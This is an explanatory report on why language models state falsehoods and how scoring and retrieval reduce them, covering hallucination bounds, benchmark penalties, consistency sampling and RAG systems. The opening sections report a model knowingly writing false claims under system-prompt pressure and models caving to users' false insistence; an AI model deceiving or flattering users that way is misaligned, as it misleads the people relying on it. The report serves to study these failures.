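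Honesty scores can also fall after improving. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more likely than those models to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) pushed it to. Its written reasoning showed that it recognized these claims as false. It made them anyway, partly because of the instructions and partly because it judged the text "low-harm".

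A checker that looks for harmful content could reasonably judge a paragraph about aliens and pyramids harmless and let it through, even if it is false. The operator's rules may even encourage false answers. In the largest group of cases on the Scale Labs leaderboard, 27% of the total, the system prompt gives the model a fact in confidence and encourages it to tell the user a different story. A checker that works from those same instructions would accept the false story and treat the true answer as a violation.

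### When the user insists

Users also put pressure on a model, often without meaning to. Someone who has misread a leaflet may repeat the mistake several times, and a model that gives way will confirm it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

A team from the Rochester Institute of Technology and the Georgia Institute of Technology tested language models with questions about films and books. In their method, HAUNT, a model first writes true and false statements about a work. The same model then judges the statements without being told which ones it wrote. Finally, a user presents the false ones as true. The team tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. WXXI News' *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* (2026) reports that some of the models went along with statements they had already identified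 as false.

The models differed widely. Republic World's *New Study Finds Claude Pushes Back, Gemini and DeepSeek Cave In* (2026) describes Claude as the most resistant, GPT and Grok as moderately so, and Gemini and DeepSeek as the weakest. The weaker models sometimes praised a nonexistent scene that the user called a favorite, and added details to it. Persistent nudging raised false agreement by nearly 29%, but without a starting rate, it is hard to tell how often a typical user would run into the problem. Film trivia is also low-stakes, and a model may be more careful with medical facts.

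The same thing could happen with the blood pressure reading. The assistant correctly places 150/95 in the stage 2 range, and the user replies, "No, my pharmacist told me that's stage 1." If the assistant answers, "You're right, thank you for correcting me," it has replaced a true claim with a false one. The new reply is modest, friendly and free of any diagnosis, and a checker that scores empathy might rate it higher than the original.

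HAUNT also suggests a partial remedy, which is to have a separate model check the claim without seeing the user's insistence. The models in the paper often recognized a false statement when no user was pressing them. This check helps when the second model already knows the answer, but not when neither model has learned the fact.

A model that resists one kind of pressure may still give in to another. In Anthropic's automated behavior tests, Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic toward users than earlier Claude models, but in MASK it gave in to a system prompt more often. Operators who want to know whether an assistant will stick to a correct answer therefore need to test it separately under pressure from the user and from the system prompt.

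### Can accuracy itself be a declared value?

A good objection is that declared values need not be limited to tone, scope and harm. A developer can include "be accurate" among them, and then a false answer violates the values whether or not the checker detects it. On this view, value-based oversight can cover facts, and the problem is badly chosen values and weak checkers.

The published documents partly support this. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes, express calibrated uncertainty, admit when it doesn't know something, volunteer information the user would probably want, and never create a false impression, even through technically true statements. These standards apply to sincere assertions, so Claude may argue a case it does not believe if a user asks for a persuasive essay.

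OpenAI's Model Spec goes further toward accuracy. In a section of its 2025 editions on avoiding factual errors, OpenAI tells its models to check their work with the tools available and to flag any remaining uncertainty. Another section ranks a confident right answer as the best outcome and a confident wrong answer as the worst, with giving no answer between them. OpenAI also tells its models not to be sycophantic. An assistant that says normal blood pressure goes up to 140/90 falls short of the Model Spec, even if it says so kindly.

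Whether a false answer meets the declared values therefore depends on what those values include. Detecting that an answer has fallen short is the harder problem, for both people and models.

To make such values easier to score, *QA-LIGN* (Dineen et al., 2025) breaks the broad principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into specific questions about a response. A judge model answers the questions, and its answers become the reward in reinforcement learning. A developer can then see which principle a response failed, which a single overall score would hide. Such a rubric can include a question about factual accuracy alongside one about tone.

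The judge still has to answer that question. It can assess tone from the response alone, but to assess accuracy it needs either evidence or the right fact in its memory, like the checker at the start of this section. If the judge and the model in training have both learned the 10% treatment threshold from older text, the judge will mark it as accurate. The accuracy score will then measure agreement between the two models, and the training will reinforce the mistake.

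A calibrated model can also give false answers. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so of every 100 claims it makes with 80% confidence, about 80 are true and about 20 are false. A checker can't judge calibration from one answer, because that requires many answers and knowing which of them were true.

Ren and colleagues raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8% by adding a line to the system prompt that told them to answer honestly and truthfully. The models still lied in many cases, and they are very old, so current models may respond differently. The experiment also measured only honesty. Such an instruction can make a model report what it has learned, but it adds no new facts.

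Anthropic has published detailed standards of honesty, but its results for Mythos 5.1, a recent model, show how much room these standards leave for factual error. In one test, the model had to answer questions on 41 subjects from memory. The score was the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 and above every other Claude model.

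Very different behavior can produce that score. A model could get it without stating anything false, by answering 57% of the questions correctly and declining the rest. It could also get it by answering every question, with 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A declared value can push a model toward either pattern, but the model can't turn an abstention into a right answer unless it finds the missing fact somewhere.

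A developer can still use values to bring facts into the process, by requiring a model to look things up, cite its sources, or decline to answer when it has none. A checker can test part of each requirement without knowing the subject.

| Declared value | What a checker can confirm from the draft and the system's log | What it needs further evidence to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Look it up | The system ran a search | The search found the right page |
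| Cite a source | The draft names a source | The source supports the claim |
| Abstain when unsure | The draft declines to answer | The answer was really out of reach |
| Be accurate | The claim agrees with the checker's memory | The claim is true |

The first three are useful because they change what the system does. A rule that requires a search can lead the assistant to the current guideline, so it may answer correctly where its memory would have failed. In the Air Canada case, a rule that the chatbot must quote the policy page for any statement about refunds would probably have prevented the mistake, though the fact would still have come from the page.

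Suppose the operator of the health assistant adds the rule "take blood pressure ranges only from the current US guideline, and name it". The assistant drafts, "According to the 2025 US guideline, 150/95 is in the stage 1 range." The draft names the right source, so a checker that looks only for a citation will pass it. The checker has to compare the claim with the guideline's table to catch the error, since 150 and 95 both fall under stage 2 there.

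## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical explanation of why language models produce plausible, confidently stated falsehoods, which the paper calls "hallucinations". It came out as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

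"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces the problem to two stages of a model's development. Some errors are bound to arise in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, even if that text contains no mistakes. Later training should remove the errors, but most of the tests developers use to judge progress give credit for lucky guesses and none for admitting ignorance.

The paper's main example is birthdays. For the 2025 preprint, OpenAI's researchers asked an open-source model for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because he was born in the autumn.

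### Writing valid text and recognizing it

A model that writes only valid text must, in effect, be able to tell valid text from invalid. Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a bound. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The bound is:

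err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- **errᵢᵢᵥ** is the share of test items that the model mislabels. The letters stand for "is it valid".
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts from above the cut-off and how often those same texts occur in the training distribution.

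The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. If the model mislabels an error as valid, it has given that error a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the test error rate.

If the model mislabels a valid text as an error, it has given that text a probability below the cut-off. A calibrated model generates texts below the cut-off, as a group, about as often as they occur in the training distribution, so the probability missing from the valid ones must go to errors. The correction terms are needed because the valid texts below the cut-off can still have a total probability of up to |V|/|E|, and the calibration can be off by δ.

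The paper extends the bound to questions and answers. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid to wrong responses is 2/364, or about 0.005. If a model mislabels 10% of the test items and δ is 0.01 (both figures are invented), it will give a wrong date at least 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.01 of the time, or about 18%.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the texts above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such simple improvements. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never be wrong, but its δ would be large, because its training text is full of answers. So the bound allows a model to make no errors if it departs from the statistics of its training text.

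The bound also helps predict which errors to expect. Spelling follows patterns that a good model learns, so pretrained models rarely misspell words. Counting the letters in a word also follows a simple rule, but language models are poorly suited to it because they read tokens rather than letters. Birthdays follow no pattern, so learning a million of them does not help a model work out another.

### Facts that appear only once

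For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a floor from the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With N training examples, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure omits the correction terms, which are small only with a lot of data. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the lower bound is about 19%. With a million examples, the term in N alone subtracts 12 percentage points.

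The argument is about facts the model has never read, not facts it read once and forgot. It builds on an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model.

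For these unseen birthdays, the proof in Kalai and colleagues' supplement treats the right date as if it were chosen at random after training, because the model's output can't depend on a date that wasn't in its training data. Any date the model gives then has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model that memorizes every answer in its training data and guesses the rest at random. Its error rate is close to the lower bound, so a calibrated model could not do much better even with a perfect memory.

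Country capitals appear often in the training text, so their singleton rate is near zero and models rarely get them wrong. The blood pressure categories are also common, since many health websites repeat them, and a current model will probably classify 150/95 correctly from memory. The opening hours of a village clinic, however, may appear on one page or none.

The singleton rate sets only a minimum for the error rate, and the actual rate can be higher. Invented references have been a notorious kind of hallucination, even though books and papers usually get several mentions, on the author's website and in other people's reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also cite a follow-up experiment by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely confirmed the relationship between hallucination,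 singletons and calibration.

### Why later training leaves the guesses in

After pretraining, developers train a model further to be helpful and accurate, which reduces hallucination. But they usually judge the result by accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. An abstention and a wrong answer both score zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365 of a point, so a model that does not know the answer scores better on average by guessing.

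Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real user chats on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would probably score a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with some factual errors could score a 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models from 2025 illustrate the effect. Both answered SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

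| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers added an instruction to guess when unsure, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its earlier score was lower because it declined to answer more often, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

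Accuracy scores affect which data and methods developers choose and which models they release. A method that replaces a thousand wrong guesses with abstentions, but also loses fifty lucky correct ones, looks worse on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

The classic remedy is to take points off for errors, as some school exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model that has probability *p* of being right can expect this score if it answers:

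p − (1 − p)L

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if *p* is above the threshold:

t = L/(1 + L)

A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer or abstain depending on the penalty.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for answering at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
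| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

An equivalent scheme gives *t* points for an abstention and nothing for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because it is easier to understand.

No single penalty for errors suits every question. A wrong guess at an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for the number of people an elevator can carry may be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which the question includes the scoring rule. A model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. Similarly, the operator of the health assistant could tell it to state a treatment threshold from memory only if it is at least 90% confident.

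### Asking the model twice

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would make consistency sampling, a known remedy for hallucination, look worth adopting. In consistency sampling, the model answers the same question twice, independently, and then checks whether its answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and if not, the user gets "I don't know". This works because a model tends to repeat what it has learned well but vary its answers when it guesses, as happened with Kalai's birthday.

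In February 2026 they tested the remedy on SimpleQA with four frontier models. The first results come from questions that did not mention the scoring. The paper gives accuracy and the score at L = 1, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting the score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right, asked once | Right, with check | Wrong, asked once | Wrong, with check |
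|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut wrong answers by about two thirds in three of the models and by a third in Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

The researchers then stated the scoring in each question, using thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With the scoring stated, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. Abstaining is pointless at a threshold of 0, so there they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead, which means the improvement in plain accuracy comes from a different procedure.

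The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, while answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored zero. The models were badly overconfident even when the question stated the exact penalty for an error.

Consistency sampling requires three calls to the model for each question instead of one, and it can't catch an error that the model has learned thoroughly. For example, a model that has learned only the old treatment threshold may give it twice, and that answer will pass the check.

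### How far the account reaches

Kalai and Vempala published a simpler version of the theory in 2024, *Calibrated language models must hallucinate*, which did not allow for models to abstain. OpenAI now says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. It also says that greater accuracy alone will not eliminate them, because some questions are impossible to answer.

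The mathematics covers pretrained models under simplified conditions. It assumes error-free training text, questions drawn from the same distribution as in training, and only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail, which is plausible, but the theory gives no error rate for a finished chatbot. The separate argument about test scores has weaker evidence. The experiment showed that open rubrics would favor one remedy. It did not involve training a model under the new scoring, so it can't show how much more reliable such a model would be.

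The proposal also doesn't fit ordinary use very well. Few people tell a chatbot how sure it has to be before it answers, and Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty are closer to real conversations. Many users would lose patience with a model that declined 63% of their questions, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA. A hedged answer such as "probably 1962, but check" is often more useful than a flat answer or a refusal, but a test that scores answers only as right, wrong or abstained has no suitable category for it.

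### Scores from memory in late 2026

Some tests now penalize errors. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025, with 6,000 questions in six domains, including health and law. It uses the L = 1 rule, under which a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. Total scores range from −100 to 100.

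At first, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By 5 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so old and new scores are not directly comparable.

Besides the net score, the company publishes accuracy and a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. The table combines the April scores on the old questions with those listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) on 1 November. Some figures are calculated from the published ones and are approximate.

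| Model and date | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 (old questions) | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but came third on the net score, because it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it did not know the right one. In November, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, but it gave wrong answers to about two thirds of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon was less accurate but declined over a third of the questions. If the penalty for each wrong answer were 3 instead of 1, the same answers would give Carbon about 45 points and Fable 5.1 about 2.

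Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4%, so Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) is not quite right to describe Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. But Argon is not among the top three on the net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A low hallucination rate alone is no great achievement, because a model can get one by declining to answer almost every question. In September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards.

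Anthropic's April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview show a similar split. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that the model scored 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned-up successor to SimpleQA. On a set of difficult questions, it got 60.1% right, was unsure about 12.9%, and got 27% wrong. The wrong answers made up about two thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly.

OpenAI's recent system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, make this comparison harder. The hallucination chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a single test, on cases that users had flagged. These cases help show whether known failures persist, but they are not a random sample of what people ask.

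A newer model can also be less accurate. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its length-adjusted score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI charted the error rates without giving exact figures. The update moved the model closer to one declared value, the rule against flattery, while its factual accuracy fell, but the comparison does not establish that the change in tone caused the errors.

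All these models still lack some facts, and sources can supply many of them, such as the new treatment threshold. But no source can establish whether the person with a reading of 150/95 has hypertension, so the assistant has to abstain on that question.

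## How retrieval-grounded generation works and how much it reduces errors

A model that was never trained on a clinic's opening hours can still state them correctly if software puts the clinic's web page in its prompt. The software may have to find that page among millions in under a second, so most of the processing happens before anyone asks a question.

### From a document collection to a cited answer

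VerifAI is an open-source search engine that answers biomedical questions from PubMed, a database of research papers. It is a convenient example because the paper *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) reports separate measurements for each stage.

The first step is to split the documents into passages. VerifAI holds 25.5 million abstracts, which average 650 tokens with their titles, but the model that indexes them accepts only 512. The software therefore cuts long abstracts at the end of the sentence nearest that limit. Part of a table is hard to interpret without its column headings, so *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of when retrieved text is enough to answer a question, repeated the headings in every part of a long table.

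The software then builds two indexes. One is a word index, which lists the passages that contain each word. VerifAI ranks the matches with BM25, a standard formula that favors passages where the question's words appear often and gives rare words more weight than common ones. Word matching works well for drug names and codes, but a search for "hypertension" can miss a passage that contains only "high blood pressure".

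A vector index can find that passage. A small model, the encoder, turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It turns the question into a vector too, and the software multiplies that vector by each passage's, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total suggests a close match. Searching the full vectors took VerifAI about 30 seconds per question, so it searches a compressed copy first and rescores only the best candidates with the full vectors. That takes about a quarter of a second.

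To combine the two searches, VerifAI divides each score by the highest score in the same search, so that both run from 0 to 1, and takes a weighted sum:

hybrid score = α · word score + β · vector score

Košprdić and colleagues tried different weights on 5,049 questions for which experts had picked the relevant articles. The table gives precision (the share of retrieved articles that were on the experts' list), adjusted for questions with few relevant articles.

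| Search method | Precision | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed's own search | 12.0% | 0.74 s |
| Vectors only | 14.4% | 0.25 s |
| Words only | 28.7% | 0.19 s |
| Both (α = 0.7, β = 0.3) | 30.8% | 0.44 s |

Keyword search contributed most to the retrieval results here. The encoder was trained on general web searches, which may explain why it performed poorly on medical vocabulary. Even the best setting missed many articles that the experts considered relevant.

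Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each of the top candidates and reorders them. It can judge relevance better than the encoder, which has to summarize a passage in numbers before anyone has asked the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) mentions that Google offers a reranker in its commercial retrieval service.

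Finally, the software puts the best passages in the prompt with the question. VerifAI supplies ten abstracts, each with its PubMed number, and tells the model to answer only from them. The model should cite a number after each claim, but a small model doesn't do this reliably without fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, VerifAI's model gave no citations in 18.2% of 908 answers and cited 26 numbers that were not in the prompt. After fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, those figures fell to 0.6% and 3. Software can catch an invented number by comparing it with the ten supplied, but finding out whether the cited abstract supports the claim takes a further check.

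### The formula from 2020

The name "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and connected a vector index of them to BART, a language model with 400 million parameters. Their system answered a question separately from each of the top five or ten passages and combined the results:

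p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

Here *x* is the question, *z* is a passage and *y* is an answer. The first factor, p(z|x), is the weight the retriever gives the passage. The second is the probability that the model produces *y* when given that passage. The sum runs over the retrieved passages.

To turn the vector scores into weights, the software raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the weights add up to 1. For example, scores of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2 become 7.39, 3.67 and 1.22, which gives weights of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

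Suppose the model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly from passage A, 0.5 from passage B and 0.1 from passage C. With those weights, the overall chance of a right answer is:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70

A worse ranking lowers it, although the passages and the model stay the same.

| Ranking | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
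| Best passage first | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| A and B swapped | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| A not found | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Order reversed | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

In this example, it is worse to rank a misleading passage first than to miss the best one altogether.

Lewis and colleagues measured the effect of ranking by replacing their trained retriever with a BM25 word search. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 31.8% on questions that people had typed into Google. But word search did slightly better at checking claims against Wikipedia, scoring 75.1% compared with 74.5%, perhaps because those claims mostly name particular people and places.

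Training adjusted the question encoder and BART together to make the right answers more probable. Under the formula, giving more weight to a passage that helps with the answer raises that probability, so the retriever could learn which passages to find without labeled examples.

A second version of the system combined the passages at each token instead of once for the whole answer. Suppose a two-token answer draws on two equally weighted passages. One passage gives the first token a probability of 0.9 and the second token 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Combining the passages once for the whole answer gives it a probability of 0.09, because each passage alone gives it 0.9 × 0.1. Combining them at each token gives both tokens a probability of 0.5, so the answer has a probability of 0.25. When Lewis and colleagues asked this version for a quiz clue about Hemingway, it drew on one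 passage to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on another to begin *A Farewell to Arms*.

Later systems dropped the sum. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes an early successor, Fusion-in-Decoder, which gives the model all the passages together. Today's chatbots do much the same by putting the passages in one long prompt, so they can compare them and combine facts from several. Ranking still matters because it determines which passages get into the prompt. The rest of the process has changed little. According to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), systems that combined word and vector search existed before the method had its name, and current ones differ mainly in the type of language model that writes the answer.

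### Finding the passages for 150/95

The guideline's table of blood pressure categories answers the question about 150/95, but the figure "150/95" doesn't appear in it. The table has only "140 or higher" and "90 or higher". A word search may therefore prefer a magazine column entitled "My reading was 150/95", even if the column is no help. With invented scores for both passages, the order depends on the weights:

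| Passage | Word score | Vector score | Hybrid, α = 0.7 | Hybrid, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline table | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Magazine column | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The column ranks first with VerifAI's weights, and the table ranks first if the weights are reversed. A reranker could correct the ranking produced by VerifAI's weights, because it processes the question and the table together and can match 150 to the range "140 or higher".

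The assistant also needs the guideline's passage on repeated readings. If the splitting has separated this passage from the table, the software has to find it too. If the prompt includes the table as G1 and the passage as G2, the model can write, "150/95 is in the range that the US guideline calls stage 2 hypertension (G1). One reading cannot show whether you have it (G2)." With only G1, it could still put the number in the right range, but it would have no source for the warning.

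### Search agents

A single search often fails when finding the answer requires looking up another fact first. In *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, Rashtchian and Juan (2026) give the example of an employee who asks for the specifications of the server used in a project. The project's documents contain only the server's ID, and the specifications are in another database. A search agent, a language model that can run several searches in a row, can find the ID in the first search and use it to look up the specifications in the next.

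Google's system works in a loop:

1. Plan: a model decides which collections to search.
2. Rewrite: it turns the request into several short queries.
3. Search: the software runs the queries and collects passages.
4. Check: another model compares the request, the passages and a rough draft, and lists what is missing.
5. Repeat: if something is missing, the system writes new queries and searches again.
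6. Answer: once the passages are sufficient, a model writes the final text.

In Google's example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions during a hospital stay. The first search finds nothing about allergies. The checking model detects the gap and generates a new search for "rashes", which finds the missing note. An agent like this needs a rule for when to stop searching, since some patients have no allergic reactions.

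Google tested the system on 824 questions that each require several facts, with a collection of 2,676 documents. It answered 90.1% correctly, even when it also had to choose the right collection out of four. Google reports an improvement of up to 34% over its standard single-search system. Google was testing its own product, and a language model graded the answers.

One search should be enough for the question about 150/95. If the person then asks what happens if their average is 135/85, the agent may need three searches to find the category, the rules on medication in that range, and the risk calculator those rules depend on.

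### The same model with and without retrieval

The fairest way to measure the benefit of retrieval is to ask one model the same questions with and without it. Joren and colleagues did this with Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, on two sets of questions that often require several facts to answer.

| Questions | Retrieval | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | No | 32.0% | 60.4% | 7.6% |
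| HotPotQA | Yes | 46.6% | 44.2% | 9.2% |
| Musique | No | 6.6% | 63.6% | 29.8% |
| Musique | Yes | 28.8% | 59.4% | 11.8% |

Retrieval increased the share of right answers on both question sets, but it reduced errors much more on HotPotQA, where wrong answers fell by 16 percentage points. On Musique, right answers rose by 22 points but wrong answers fell by only 4, because most of the gain came from questions the model had previously declined to answer. Reporting only accuracy would make retrieval look much better at preventing false statements on Musique than it was.

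Lewis and colleagues asked people to compare quiz clues that BART wrote with and without retrieval. In 452 comparisons, the evaluators judged the clue written with retrieval more factual 42.7% of the time, and the clue written without it 7.1% of the time. The system with retrieval also answered 44.5% of the Google questions correctly, while a larger model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval answered at most 36.6% correctly.

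In one of two newer comparisons in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Google's researchers rewrote simple questions so that answering took two steps, for example by replacing "John Lennon" with "Yoko Ono's spouse" in a question about his birthplace. Search modestly improved the accuracy of the Gemini models available at the time, from 30% to 38%.

The second comparison uses the researchers' search test, from which they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. Its score without search is therefore zero by design. With search, it answered 60% of the remaining 1,884 questions correctly. This exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because the model would probably have got a few of them right on a second try without search. The result still shows that search can supply many facts that a model can't produce from memory.

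Stronger models did better on the same test with the same search engine. The figures for wrong answers in this table are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Right | No answer | Wrong | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | 75.3% | 5.4% | 19.3% | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% | 4.0 |

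These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The questions are deliberately hard, so the error rates don't show how often the models make mistakes in everyday use. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the four with the fewest searches, so searching more often did not guarantee a better result. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the fewest wrong answers because it declined more questions. It scored only 30.6% on the suite's memory test, but that test has different questions, so the difference between its memory and search scores does not measure the effect of search.

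Retrieval also lets operators update a system without retraining it. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked their system who held each one. It correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders using the 2016 edition of Wikipedia and 68% of the 2018 leaders using the 2018 edition. When the edition and the year did not match, accuracy dropped to 12% or less. Similarly, the operator of a health assistant can switch from the 2017 guideline to the 2025 one in an afternoon, provided they also remove the old one.

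### Why errors remain when the sources are sound

Retrieval sometimes misses the right passage. In Lewis and colleagues' claim-checking test, the top passage came 71% of the time from an article that human annotators had marked as evidence. At least one of the top ten passages came from such an article in 90% of cases, so in the other 10% the model had none of the marked evidence. Retrieving more passages helps but also brings in more irrelevant text.

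A passage can also be on the right subject without containing the answer. Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the research with Joren, give an example in their 2025 article. The question is which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that error 404 means the server can't find a page is highly relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

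Joren and colleagues call retrieved text sufficient if one could construct a plausible answer to the question from it. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a system can apply this definition before anyone knows the right answer. Even an outdated guideline can therefore be sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly on 93% of 115 human-labelled examples.

The researchers then compared how models answered those examples when the text was sufficient and when it was not.

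| Model | Retrieved text | Right | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
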